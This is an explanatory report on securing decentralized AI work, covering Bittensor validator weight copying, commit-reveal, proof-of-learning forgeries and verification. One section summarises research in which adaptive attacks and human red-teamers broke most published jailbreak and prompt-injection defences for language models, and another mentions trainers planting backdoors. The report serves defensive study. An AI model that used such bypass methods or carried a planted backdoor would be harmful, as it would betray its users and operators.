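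Attackers may not benefit from practising on an undefended model when their target is undefended. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared defended and undefended versions of the same image models. Attacks practised on defended models cut accuracy to 13.16 percent for defended targets and 26.58 percent for undefended ones. Attacks practised on undefended models left accuracy at 48.09 percent for defended targets and 32.88 percent for undefended ones. An attacker with these results would use a defended stand-in whether or not the target was defended, so an announcement would not change that choice.

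The disagreement may come from how much each experiment let an attacker change an image. Awad and colleagues allowed changes of 16/255, four times the ImageNet limit in Fenaux and colleagues' experiment on 181 models. Wang and colleagues argue that such large changes can damage an image for almost any classifier, which makes attacks appear to transfer better than they do. In their tests at 16/255, a simple attack built on one defended model fooled undefended models 78.5 percent of the time on average. At 4/255, the same method, built on a defended version of a different model, fooled the undefended version of that model 5.6 percent of the time. Fenaux and colleagues' smaller limit therefore seems the better test of changes that people can't see, but their result may not apply to attackers who don't mind making visible changes.

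A hidden draw also offers less protection when an attacker can try again. Suppose an altered image fools one of two models, and the defender picks between them at random for every query. The attacker has a 50 percent chance of succeeding on the first attempt and a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, demonstrated the effect with a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. When they resubmitted the same images, the version with fresh noise eventually made mistakes that a version with fixed noise avoided. Hidden draws are more useful where the attacker loses something by failing, such as a worker's stake.

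Fenaux and colleagues chose transfer attacks because companies guard their weights and can limit queries. In a decentralized network, a worker that runs the model on its own machine already has the weights and can see which model it received. It can attack that model directly, without a stand-in, and would learn nothing new from an announcement. The experiment covers only image classifiers and a single yes-or-no fact, so it gives little evidence of how much it would help attackers to publish how a defence works, or to announce one for a language model.

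### Why publish a defence at all

A secret defence may not work. Its developers can test it against the attacks they know about, but a defence that stops those may fail against an adaptive attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models under Kerckhoffs's assumption that the attacker knows the design. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user coaxes a model into giving harmful answers. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email.

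Most of the developers had reported attack success close to zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted automated searches to each defence and also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. They broke most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time. Two of the defences use the prompt to keep the model focused on the user's request. A standard set of known attacks succeeded as rarely as 1 percent of the time against these two, but an adapted search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both.

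Outsiders could discover this because the developers had published their defences. If the defences had stayed secret, their users might still be relying on the near-zero figures. The errors are far larger than the worst effect of an announcement in the image experiment, which was 1.04 points, but the two results can't be compared directly because they come from different kinds of model and attack.

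Secrecy doesn't stop attackers from adapting, either, if they can query the system. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences for web-browsing AI agents against a simulated attacker, which gets up to ten rounds and uses the responses to improve its attack. It also cites a group that got past all eight of the prompt-injection defences the group tested.

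*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports a similar problem with privacy defences, which try to prevent attackers from reconstructing a model's training images. Researchers had kept testing these defences with fixed attacks and settings. Simple adjustments to the attacks recovered substantially more of the images, so weak tests had made the defences seem more effective than they were.

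Some defences hold up under such testing. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates prompt injections tailored to each defence, raised attack success against one filter from 6.6 to 14.8 percent on GPT-4o-mini but had little success against two other defences, Progent and ROPE. Progent left the agent able to complete fewer than 7 percent of its ordinary tasks in one set of tests, while ROPE avoided a large loss. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested image defences that compress and rebuild each picture, and found that one lost its protection under adapted attacks, while two that rebuilt more realistic pictures lost little. Users have good reason to prefer a defence that has survived this kind of attack, and a secret defence has had little chance to face one.

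Publication helps only if outsiders can run what the developers publish. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break image defences when given the papers and the code. The best combination of agents broke 37 percent of the real implementations, and newer agents would probably break more. To get working defences for the test, the researchers selected 211 papers with public code, but after a few hours' work on each, they could reproduce only 46. The rest mostly failed because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions.

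## Public scores: validators who copy each other on Bittensor

Bittensor discloses much more than a company that announces a single defence. It publishes every score that validators give to workers, along with the stake behind each one. Some validators discovered that copying these scores cost less than testing the workers themselves, and often earned them more.

Bittensor is a collection of markets called subnets, each for one kind of AI work, such as text generation, image generation or protein folding. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 active subnets in March 2026, each with up to 256 participants. Workers do the subnet's task and validators score them. The network pays in newly created tokens, of which 41 percent go to the workers, 41 percent to the validators and 18 percent to the subnet's owner, who writes its rules.

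A validator's stake is also its voting power. Token holders who don't want to run a validator can delegate their tokens to one, which by default keeps 18 percent of what those tokens earn. A validator with good returns therefore attracts more stake and gains more influence over the scores.

### How Yuma Consensus turns scores into pay

Bittensor pays validators for agreeing with one another because no formula gives the correct score for a picture or a summary. It uses a procedure called Yuma Consensus, which runs about every 72 minutes. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out the calculation.

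Each validator in effect divides 100 points among the workers. For each worker, the procedure finds the stake-weighted median, which is the highest score for which validators who together hold at least half the stake gave that score or more. It then lowers any score above the median to the median, which is called clipping, and pays workers in proportion to their clipped scores, weighted by stake.

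Clipping stops a minority of validators from enriching their own workers. If they give one of those workers 90 points but validators with most of the stake give it 5, the 90 counts as 5.

The validators' own pay depends on the same clipped scores. Let Sᵢ be validator i's share of the stake and cᵢⱼ its clipped score for worker j. Worker j's share of the workers' pay is

Iⱼ = Σₖ Sₖcₖⱼ / Σₘ Σₖ Sₖcₖₘ

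Validator i also acquires a "bond" in worker j, equal to the part of j's support that came from i:

Bᵢⱼ = Sᵢcᵢⱼ / Σₖ Sₖcₖⱼ

The validator earns Σⱼ BᵢⱼIⱼ. The total support for worker j is on the bottom of the bond and on the top of the worker's share, so it cancels:

validator i's share of the validators' pay = SᵢTᵢ / Σₖ SₖTₖ, where Tᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ

Tᵢ, which Bittensor calls validator trust, is the number of points a validator has left after clipping. A validator's earnings per unit of stake are therefore proportional to Tᵢ, and it keeps all 100 points only if it gives no worker more than the median. This simple formula assumes the default penalty for scores above the median. It also ignores smoothing. Bittensor typically combines 10 percent of the new bond with 90 percent of the old one, so one round changes a validator's pay only slightly.

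### Earning more by testing nobody

Suppose Ana and Ben each hold 40 percent of the stake and Carla holds 20 percent. In the first round all three test the workers and disagree a little.

| | Stake | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Points left after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| Ben | 40% | 30 | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| Carla | 20% | 40 | 20 | 40 | 90 |
| Median | | 40 | 30 | 30 | |

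Any two of the validators hold more than half the stake, so the median is the middle score. Each validator loses 10 points to clipping, and they split the pay in proportion to their stake.

In the next round, the workers perform as before, and Ana and Ben give the same scores. Carla tests nobody and submits the published medians, 40, 30 and 30. The medians don't change. Ana and Ben again have 90 points left, but Carla keeps all 100. The stake-weighted total is 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 90 + 0.2 × 100 = 92, so Carla receives 20/92, or 21.7 percent of the pay, for 20 percent of the stake. Ana receives 39.1 percent for 40 percent of the stake. Per unit of stake, Carla earns 11 percent more than Ana, and she also avoids the cost of testing.

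Carla does better because the median averages out some of the differences between validators, so it predicts the next median better than one honest opinion does. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large copiers used this strategy and earned higher returns than any single honest validator.

New validators have another reason to copy. Taostats' *Weight Copying* explains that workers on some subnets ignore requests from validators with little stake. A newcomer needs good returns to attract stake, but without stake it can't test the workers properly. It can copy other validators' scores until enough people delegate to it.

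A few copiers do limited harm, because they mostly add weight to a median that honest validators have set. But if copiers hold more than half the stake and all submit last round's medians, those medians carry over to this round, because more than half the stake supports them and less than half supports anything higher. A worker that had stopped working would keep its score, and if a validator noticed and moved its points to better workers, clipping would remove those points.

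### Why the scores have to be public

Bittensor could prevent copying by never publishing the scores, but workers would then have to trust whoever calculated their pay. When the scores and stakes are public, anyone can repeat the calculation. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* gives this as the reason the scores must be public.

Public payment records also let people check whether workers receive their official 41 percent share. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026), a report from the cryptocurrency broker FalconX, cites data showing that in April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99 percent of the tokens meant for their workers. Subnets can benefit from this because workers who receive fewer tokens have fewer to sell.

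Outsiders can use the public record of scores to check how Bittensor divided the money, but not whether a validator tested anyone. Validators do their testing on their own machines, and a copied score is identical to one that came from testing.

In its working paper *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), Opentensor, the organization that developed the network, tried to define copying by comparing scores over time, but this did not reliably identify the copier. If Carla's scores follow Ana's after a short delay, Carla seems to be the copier, but Ana's scores may in turn resemble what Carla reported much earlier. An honest validator with a slow connection can also look like a copier. Opentensor therefore tried to make copying unprofitable.

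### Commit-reveal and time-lock encryption

Carla's strategy works because she can see recent scores. Opentensor's solution was to hide each round's scores for a while, using a commit-reveal procedure:

1. The validator chooses its scores and draws a random number. It hashes the two together, signs the result and sends this commitment to the blockchain, Bittensor's shared public record, before a first deadline.
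2. The blockchain stores the commitment, where everyone can see it.
3. The validator publishes the scores and the random number before a second deadline.
4. The blockchain hashes them again. If the result matches the commitment, the scores count. If it doesn't match, or the validator sends nothing, the validator's scores from the previous round remain in force.

The random number prevents guesses and also hides repeated scores. Without it, a validator that gave the same scores in two rounds would send the same commitment twice. A copier who kept a list of old commitments and their revealed scores could then recognize the repeat and copy the scores before the deadline.

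A validator could abuse the third step by waiting for the others to reveal their scores and then deciding whether revealing its own would help or hurt its validator trust. Carla could commit to a guess every round and reveal only the guesses that turned out close to the median.

Bittensor removed this choice with time-lock encryption, which locks a message until a set time. It relies on Drand, a network that publishes a new random value on a fixed schedule. Each value also provides the key to every message locked until that moment. A validator's software encrypts the scores for a future Drand value. When that value appears, the blockchain decrypts the scores automatically, so validators no longer have to reveal them. Until then nobody can decrypt the scores, including the validator that sent them. Validators do, however, depend on Drand not to release keys early or late.

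Only a round's scores are secret, and only for a limited time. A leak would let copiers profit for that round, but it wouldn't reveal the next round's scores.

### When old scores lose money

Under commit-reveal, Carla can see only older medians. Suppose worker 1 breaks down before the next round. Ana now gives 10, 50 and 40 points, and Ben gives 10, 45 and 45. Carla submits the old medians of 40, 30 and 30. The new medians are 10, 45 and 40, so Ana and Ben each have 95 points left and Carla has 70. She earns 26 percent less per unit of stake than they do. If no worker had changed, she would still have earned 11 percent more. The delay hurts her only if the workers' relative performance changes while the scores are hidden.

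Opentensor offers a proof that copying can be less profitable than honest testing under commit-reveal. The proof assumes that all the other validators are honest and see the same thing, and that a fair coin toss decides which of two sets of scores they report each round. A copier who submits the best response to the previous round is wrong half the time. If being wrong costs 10 tokens, the copier loses an average of 5 tokens per round, so honest testing is better if it costs less than 5 tokens per round.

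Opentensor chose the coin toss to make old scores as uninformative as possible. If the workers' performance changed in only one round out of twenty, the copier would lose half a token on average, and copying would be more profitable than testing whenever testing cost more than that. The proof therefore shows that copying loses under some sequence of reports, but gives no reason to think that such sequences are typical. It also covers only one round at a time, and Opentensor lists extending it to many rounds as an open problem.

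The proof also has a gap. Opentensor assumes that the best possible reward differs between the two sets of scores, but the proof requires that a report suited to one set loses money when the honest validators report the other. The same report could be the best response to both sets, even if it earned more in one case, and then a copier would lose nothing by using old information. Assuming the loss directly would repair the proof, but whether copiers suffer that loss on real subnets is an empirical question.

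### The simulation on 30 subnets

In the same paper, Opentensor tested the idea on historical scores and stakes from 30 subnets, covering about 46 hours. It added an artificial validator with 5 percent of the stake that always submitted the most recent median it could see. Opentensor then hid the scores for different periods, up to 22.8 hours, and compared the copier's return per unit of stake with the median validator's.

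A ratio of 1 means that the copier earns as much as the median validator. Below 1, people who have delegated to the copier can earn more elsewhere, so it should gradually lose their stake. But it may still have reason to copy with its own stake. If it stopped validating and delegated that stake to an honest validator, it would also do no work, but it would keep only 82 percent of the return after the standard 18 percent fee. Copying therefore earns more than delegating until the ratio falls to 0.82.

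| Shortest delay that brought the copier's ratio below 1 | Number of subnets |
|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 5 |
| 3.6 to 6 hours | 3 |
| 8.4 to 10.8 hours | 6 |
| 13.2 to 15.6 hours | 4 |
| 22.8 hours | 2 |
| No delay tested was enough | 10 |

The ratio fell below 1 on 20 of the 30 subnets. It did not reach 0.82 on any subnet, so Opentensor expected copiers to remain. On five of the 20, a long enough delay lowered the ratio to only about 0.95. On most of the 20, delays longer than six hours made little further difference. On a few subnets the copier's return sometimes rose as the delay grew, which Opentensor could not readily explain. Copiers generally did better where validators' scores were further from the median, as the example suggests, because those validators lose more points to clipping.

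The ratio compares only rewards, so a copier at 0.95 could still make more profit than an honest validator, who has to pay for testing. The data covers only two days, too short to show how copiers would fare as workers' performance changes over weeks. Opentensor also replayed fixed scores, so the simulation can't show how validators would have behaved if their scores had really been hidden.

### The current claim and the evidence since 2024

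In August 2026, Bittensor stated that commit-reveal exists "to make weight copying impossible", but further down the same page it conceded that "nothing can prevent weight copying" if rankings of workers are too static. The 2024 results fit the second statement much better.

The default delay doesn't support the stronger claim either. It is one round, or about 72 minutes, according to Bittensor's *commit_reveal_period*, although subnet owners can extend it to as many as 100 rounds. In the simulation, a delay of one round brought the copier's ratio below 1 on only five of the 30 subnets. More subnets probably use the feature now, though, because it was off by default in October 2025 and Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled* lists it as on by default for new subnets.

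Bittensor advises subnet owners to demand continuous improvement from workers, so that old scores become inaccurate. This suits a subnet that trains better models every week. It is less helpful for one that sells storage, where customers want workers to perform the same way every day, because steady performance keeps old scores accurate enough to copy.

For subnets where scores change slowly, Bittensor recommends liquid alpha, which adjusts how quickly validators' bonds respond to new scores. *BT Consensus based Weights* argues that liquid alpha can penalize copiers enough to remove any reason to copy, but its simulations showed limits as well as benefits.

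Independent evidence from 2025 and 2026 is scarce. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* reports that TrustedStake, a firm that manages people's stake, promised never to delegate that stake to copiers. The firm said the difference in returns between copiers and other validators was "now negligible", and credited both its own system and Bittensor's defences. It gave no figures, and it has an interest in reassuring customers.

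FlowSniper Research (2026), the research arm of a trading product, measured the returns of 25 leading validators across all 128 subnets. Four validators together had the best returns in 91 percent of the subnets, and one alone had the best in 52 percent. Copying could produce this pattern, because someone who copies medians needs no expertise in any subnet's task. A few large firms with good testing software could also produce it, and the summary figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

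Bittensor's scores become public once the delay ends, so anyone could improve on Opentensor's simulation by repeating it with current data and each subnet's actual delay.

### What the delay costs newcomers

Places on a subnet are limited, and the network removes poor performers to make room for others. A newcomer is safe from removal for an immunity period while validators evaluate its work. If the scores stay hidden for longer than that period, the network may remove a good worker before its scores have counted. Bittensor therefore warns subnet owners to keep the immunity period longer than the delay in revealing scores.

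In the 2024 data, 14 of the 30 subnets had an immunity period of 5,000 blocks, or about 17 hours (Bittensor adds a block to its record every 12 seconds). On two of them, the copier's ratio fell below 1 only with a delay of 22.8 hours. With that delay, a newcomer's immunity would have ended about six hours before its first scores appeared. Opentensor recommends extending the immunity period by the length of the delay, but on those two subnets this would have let even a useless newcomer keep its place for about 39 hours.

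Delay also affects established workers, because the network pays them according to old scores. A worker that breaks down continues to earn until its scores are updated, and one that improves is not paid more until then.

### Peer prediction

Opentensor proposed commit-reveal only for tasks where the correct answer becomes known later, such as weather forecasting. For images and summaries, where no correct answer ever becomes known, the paper recommended peer prediction. This method pays people according to how their reports compare with other people's, and is designed so that honest reports earn the most.

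In one version, the payment rule rewards two validators when their verdicts on the same answer match and penalizes them when their verdicts on unrelated answers match. Suppose half of all answers are good, and Ana and Ben each judge correctly 90 percent of the time. Their verdicts on the same answer match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and their verdicts on different answers match with probability 0.5. If the reward and the penalty are one token each, Ana and Ben each earn 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32 tokens on average. If both call every answer good without looking, their verdicts always match in both comparisons, so the penalty cancels the reward and they earn nothing.

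The verdicts still have to stay secret until both validators have submitted them. If Ben could read Ana's first, he would match her every time on the same answer and half the time on unrelated ones. He would earn 0.5 tokens, more than he could by judging for himself. But old verdicts would no longer help him if each round used new answers.

*Proof of Quality* (2024), a design for another network, also scores individual answers. Several assessors run a specified scoring model on the same question and answer. To deter lazy assessors from copying scores, the design adds a two-phase procedure with encryption. Each score belongs to a particular answer, so a copier can't submit the previous round's score as Carla did.

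Bittensor would have to change considerably to use peer prediction. Its validators often divide the testing among themselves, so they may not judge the same answers, and having several judge each answer would cost more. The basic version of peer prediction also requires everyone to know how likely different combinations of verdicts are. Opentensor adds that Bittensor divides a fixed amount of money each round, whereas earlier work on peer prediction lets payments vary freely. The paper also mentions testing validators with answers of known quality, but leaves this for later work.

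### Proving the calculation

Inference Labs' *Proof-of-Weights* describes a more direct approach, in which a validator would have to submit a zero-knowledge proof that it had run the subnet's scoring program. The subnet's owner would convert the program into a form that supports such proofs and publish a key for checking them. The validator would test workers as usual and record the inputs and results of the scoring. At the end of the round, a separate machine would turn that record into a proof, which the blockchain would check together with the scores. Each proof would include the validator's public key, so another validator couldn't submit it as its own.

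Validators without a valid proof would lose part of their trust and therefore their pay. In Inference Labs' simulation, a copier had a clear advantage without a penalty. With a 40 percent penalty, it would have earned more by delegating its stake to a validator that supplied proofs. Unlike commit-reveal, the penalty would work even if the workers' performance never changed.

The proof would establish that the scores followed from the inputs, but not necessarily that the inputs came from real tests. A copier might search for made-up worker responses that produce the median scores, then generate a valid proof from them. Having workers sign their responses would make this harder, though a validator could still collude with workers. The proposal also requires changes to Bittensor's blockchain. Inference Labs has a commercial interest in the idea, since it made the proposal for Subnet 2 and recommends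 producing the proofs there.

Inference Labs regards some copying as harmless. If one validator can prove that it scored the workers properly, others could check the proof and copy its scores without repeating the tests. That seems reasonable for scoring programs that always give the same result for the same input. But where validators need judgement, or each sees only some of the answers, copying would remove the independent opinions that Bittensor's median is supposed to combine.

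### How decentralized is Bittensor?

The median protects workers only if honest validators hold most of the stake. A validator with more than half the stake sets every median by itself, and Yuma Consensus then pays the others for agreeing with it. Bittensor calculates that when honest scores vary widely, even an attacker with 40 percent of the stake can eventually gain a majority if its workers supply at least 30 percent of the useful work.

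*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined records from 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. On the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held about 90 percent of the stake. On more than half the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets held 51 percent of the stake, enough to control the scores if their owners colluded. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company.

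Their percentages may overstate the concentration. Some subnets had more than 10,000 wallets in the data, but a subnet now has room for only 256 participants at a time, so the totals probably include many who had left. Most wallets also belonged to workers, who don't vote on scores. Still, among validators alone, the richest 1 percent held about 66 percent of the stake on the median subnet.

Lui and Sun suggest tying validators' pay more closely to validator trust, partly to discourage copying. This could easily encourage copying instead, because validator trust measures agreement with the median. Where recent scores are visible or change slowly, a copier like Carla gets the highest trust.

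Critics also dispute who controls the rules. In April 2026, Covenant, an AI lab that ran three of the 15 most valuable subnets, left Bittensor and complained that co-founder Jacob Steeves had too much control. The network's token fell 24 percent within hours. Gaspar, who discloses that he benefits from greater interest in Bittensor, writes that Steeves dispelled many of the allegations. Gaspar also reports that the network aims to fully decentralize its governance by the end of 2026, which suggests that its governance was not fully decentralized when Covenant left.

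## Public rules for proving training: proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Bittensor's validators score what workers produce, but the scores don't show how the workers produced it. A worker paid to train a model can keep a record of the training so that a stranger can repeat part of it and compare results. The stranger has to accept small differences, or honest workers would fail. Anyone who knows how large a difference will pass can try to forge a record that stays within the limit.

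Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed such a protocol in *Proof-of-Learning* for two uses. The owner of a stolen model could prove they had trained it, and a company that spread training over untrusted machines could check that each had done its share.

### What the trainer hands over

Training proceeds in steps. At each one, the program runs the model on a small batch of examples and calculates the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error:

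new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

A full run may take tens of thousands of steps or more, so the trainer saves a checkpoint only every k steps. The trainer hands over these checkpoints, the order of the batches, signatures that identify the data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step.

The verifier first checks that the starting weights look like a fresh random draw, since a cheat might otherwise start from a finished model. It then loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps with the same batches, and measures the distance d between its own result W′ and the trainer's next checkpoint W. It accepts the interval if

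d(W, W′) ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerance. In a run of 10,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100, repeating one interval costs the verifier 1 percent of the training.

For each epoch (one pass through the training data), Jia and colleagues' verifier repeats only the few intervals in which the weights moved furthest, on the theory that a forged record will contain suspicious jumps.

### Why honest results differ

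Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Graphics cards keep more digits, but they divide long sums among many small processors, and different cards divide them differently. Each training step starts from the previous step's result, so small differences carry over into later steps. The longer the interval, the larger the differences the verifier has to accept.

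The tolerance must therefore be larger than the biggest error in an honest repeat. It must also be much smaller than the distance between two models trained separately on the same data, or the verifier would accept one in place of the other.

### The forgeries and the 2022 analysis

Jia and colleagues claimed that forging a record takes at least as much work as training. They calculated this for a forger who has the finished model and goes backwards, searching for the checkpoint that came before each one. They also considered several other strategies and found no advantage in them, but they did not prove that every forgery would take a lot of work.

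Later that year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported forgeries that passed the check and took less computation than honest training. They applied the technique behind adversarial images to the training data, which the protocol's assumptions allowed a forger to alter. In most of their settings, the forged records matched the verifier's results more closely than honest records did.

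All seven researchers who proposed the original protocol later helped re-examine it. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) could not get one of the 2021 forgeries to work, and found that another worked only if the verifier used long intervals and a loose tolerance. In one test, the forgery failed when they made the 100-step interval and 10 percent tolerance each about ten times smaller. The verifier chooses these settings, so it could have prevented that attack.

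However, the group also found forgeries that needed less computation and didn't depend on such settings. One used less computation per checkpoint than running the model once on a batch, whereas ten steps of honest training use about as much as 30 such runs. It passed even when the verifier repeated every interval, because the verifier used one fixed tolerance for the whole run, and a margin that suits some steps is too generous for others. A second forgery exploited the public rule for choosing intervals. The forger trained honestly on the five intervals per epoch that the rule would select and faked the rest.

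Fang and colleagues suggested a tolerance that scales with the size of the update, meaning the change in the weights over an interval. If g is the trainer's update and g′ the verifier's, the verifier accepts when

‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

With α = 1, this rule stopped every forgery known at the time. It also keeps the angle between the two updates below 60 degrees, because the updates and their difference form a triangle in which the difference must be the shortest side. That still leaves a forger considerable room, and Fang and colleagues don't claim that the rule is the best possible.

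They could not prove any version of the protocol secure, partly because nobody has a good enough model of hardware noise. They did prove that there is a smallest tolerance that accepts a given share of honest steps, and a largest tolerance that keeps accepted forgeries below a given rate. If the first exceeds the second, no tolerance meets both requirements. Finding either number requires knowing how the noise behaves throughout training, which varies with the machine and the software.

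A verifier who checks only part of a record would need a small set of steps whose correctness guarantees that all the others are correct, and nobody knows how to find one. It is also unknown whether someone who has the finished weights can find a genuine training path to them with less computation than training requires. Fang and colleagues trained the same small network repeatedly with different random choices, and the resulting weights differed by more than their typical size. A forger is therefore unlikely to reach the same model by chance, but there may still be a shortcut that starts from the stolen weights.

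### How many random checks are enough

A verifier can avoid the predictable choice by picking steps at random. If the trainer has faked a share f of the steps and the verifier repeats n of them, the chance that all n are honest is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching the trainer is therefore

p = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 50 checks, a trainer who fakes 5 percent of the steps is caught about 92 percent of the time, and one who fakes 1 percent about 39 percent of the time. This assumes that rerunning a faked step always exposes it and that the run is long enough that checking the same step twice has little effect on the odds. Under these assumptions, 50 checks work as well on a million steps as on ten thousand.

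Small cheats are much harder to catch. The verifier needs 299 checks for a 95 percent chance of catching a trainer who fakes 1 percent of the steps, and 2,995 checks if the trainer fakes 0.1 percent.

These figures hold only if the verifier draws the steps after the trainer has committed to the whole record. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and the trainer learns which 50 the verifier will repeat before committing to the record. It can do those 50 honestly, fake the other 950, and pass every time. Committing to every checkpoint before the draw prevents this, because the trainer can no longer replace a fake checkpoint when the verifier asks for it.

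The trainer must not be able to influence the draw either. If software calculated the draw from the commitment alone, a trainer could make harmless changes to its record and compute the draw for each version before submitting one. A trainer who fakes 5 percent of the steps escapes 50 checks 7.7 percent of the time, so it would need to try about 13 versions on average to find one that passes. The draw should also depend on a random value that appears only after the commitment. As with the hidden choice of image classifier, the verifier can publish the odds as long as it hides the draw.

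### The penalty that makes cheating unprofitable

A 39 percent chance of getting caught may be enough to deter a trainer that has something to lose. Let R be the payment for the job, C the cost of honest training, S the amount a cheat saves, and V any private gain from a successful cheat, such as the value of a backdoor (hidden behaviour that the trainer plants in the model). A trainer who is caught loses the payment and a deposit L. The expected profits are:

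- honest trainer: R − C
- cheating trainer: (1 − p)(R + V) − pL − (C − S)

Honesty pays better when p(R + L) > S + (1 − p)V, so the deposit has to satisfy

L > (S + (1 − p)V) / p − R

Suppose honest training costs 100 tokens, the job pays 120, and the verifier makes 50 checks. The table gives the deposit needed to deter a trainer who only wants to save work and one who would gain 1,000 tokens from a backdoor.

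| Steps faked | Chance of getting caught | Deposit against saving work | Deposit against a 1,000-token backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | none | none |
| 1% | 39% | none | about 1,410 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | none | about 19,400 |

Deterring the lazy trainer requires no deposit, because the trainer saves little compared with the payment it risks. Faking 1 percent of the steps saves 1 token and loses an average of 47. The trainer with a backdoor can lower its risk by faking fewer steps without reducing its gain. Random checks with moderate deposits are therefore good at preventing skipped work but much less effective against sabotage.

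Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a protocol around this kind of calculation in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*. They aimed to make cheating unprofitable on average for a financially motivated trainer, rather than to catch every false record. The trainer divides the run into stages and posts a hash of the weights after each one. The verifier then uses its own secret randomness to choose which stages to repeat, so the choice is made only after the hashes are posted.

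In their protocol, trainers may race for a single payment. A trainer who fakes most of the work can submit early, and without a deposit it loses little if it is caught. Zhao and colleagues prove that, even without a penalty, honest training is still the most profitable strategy if the number of checked stages grows with the logarithm of the total. With a penalty comparable to the payment, checking a fixed number of stages is enough.

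Their experiments, for example, use 1,000 stages and a payment of twice the training cost. If a trainer who finishes honestly has at least 37 percent of the chance of winning that an instant submission would have, their formulas give 31 checked stages without a penalty, and 3 with a penalty equal to the payment. These numbers are sufficient, but fewer checks might also work.

### Paying verifiers to look

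If the penalties work and nobody cheats, a verifier can report "success" every time without repeating any of the training and always be right. Zhao and colleagues call this the Verifier's Dilemma. It resembles the problem on Bittensor, where a validator could get paid for copying scores.

Their solution gives verifiers something to find in honest records. The trainer secretly picks some stages, 20 percent in the experiments, and trains each with one of two alternative random seeds, numbers that determine the order of the examples. These "flags" don't harm the model. The trainer commits to the list of flags, and verifiers earn a reward for each one they identify. A verifier who guesses which of the two seeds the trainer used is wrong half the time, and then loses more than a correct guess would have earned.

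The flags also make cheating harder to detect. A verifier that can't reproduce a stage with the normal seed tries one of the two alternatives, and if that fails too, it assumes the stage used the other one. A trainer who labels a fake stage as a flag therefore escapes half the time even if the verifier checks that stage. If the verifier checks 50 stages, its chance of catching a trainer who fakes 5 percent of all stages falls from 92 to 72 percent. If the trainer fakes only 1 percent, the chance falls from 39 to 22 percent.

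Zhao and colleagues say assigned seeds can replace the tolerance because the trainer and verifier then process the same examples in the same order. But the 2021 record already listed the batch order, and hardware noise remained. They acknowledge that machines may round differently and suggest high precision with a tolerance too small for any meaningful attack. They ran their experiments on one computer with two small image tasks, so the results provide little evidence about whether this would work across a network of different machines.

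The seeds also prevent a trainer from submitting a model that it prepared earlier or took from someone else, because the network derives the seeds from its latest block and the trainer's identity. In the experiments, the only forgeries that passed were those in which the trainer did part of the work honestly.

### Exact replay and a referee

Gensyn, a company that builds decentralized training systems, tried to remove the noise. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, a library that makes different graphics cards add numbers in the same order. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a long sum. RepOps lets the card calculate many entries at once but adds the terms of each one in a fixed order. Honest machines then produce results that are identical down to the last bit, so the verifier can set the tolerance to zero, which leaves no margin for a forger who reads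 the rule to exploit.

Settling disputes also takes little computation when results are exact. In Verde, a client gives the same job to two or more trainers. If their final results match, the client accepts them. If they differ, a referee looks for the first point of disagreement, an approach that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed for ordinary programs in 2013.

Suppose two trainers disagree about the result of an 8,000-step run. Each has saved 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps, and sends the referee their hashes. The first eleven match and the twelfth doesn't, so the disagreement began between steps 4,401 and 4,800. The trainers repeat those 400 steps and send a hash every 20 steps, then repeat the 20 steps where the hashes first differ and send a hash for each. This identifies the disputed step after repeating 420 steps, about 5 percent of the run.

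Repeating a single training step of a large model may still be too much work for the referee, so the search continues inside the step. Each trainer lists the hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the step, and the referee finds the first operation on which the trainers disagree. If they disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee checks the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee asks for proof of where it came from. The referee has to repeat the operation only if they disagree about the output. Repeating it takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The hash for each step commits the trainer to its list of operations, so the trainer can't change the list during the dispute.

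The client gets the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. But if every trainer submits the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. Trainers could collude to do this, or one could copy another's hash after seeing it. To prevent copying, all trainers should commit to their results before any of them reveals a hash, as Bittensor's validators do with scores.

Fixing the order of additions slows the machines down. The table gives the extra time that RepOps needed compared with standard software.

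| Model and graphics card | Running the model | Training or fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights, T4 | 74% | 258% |
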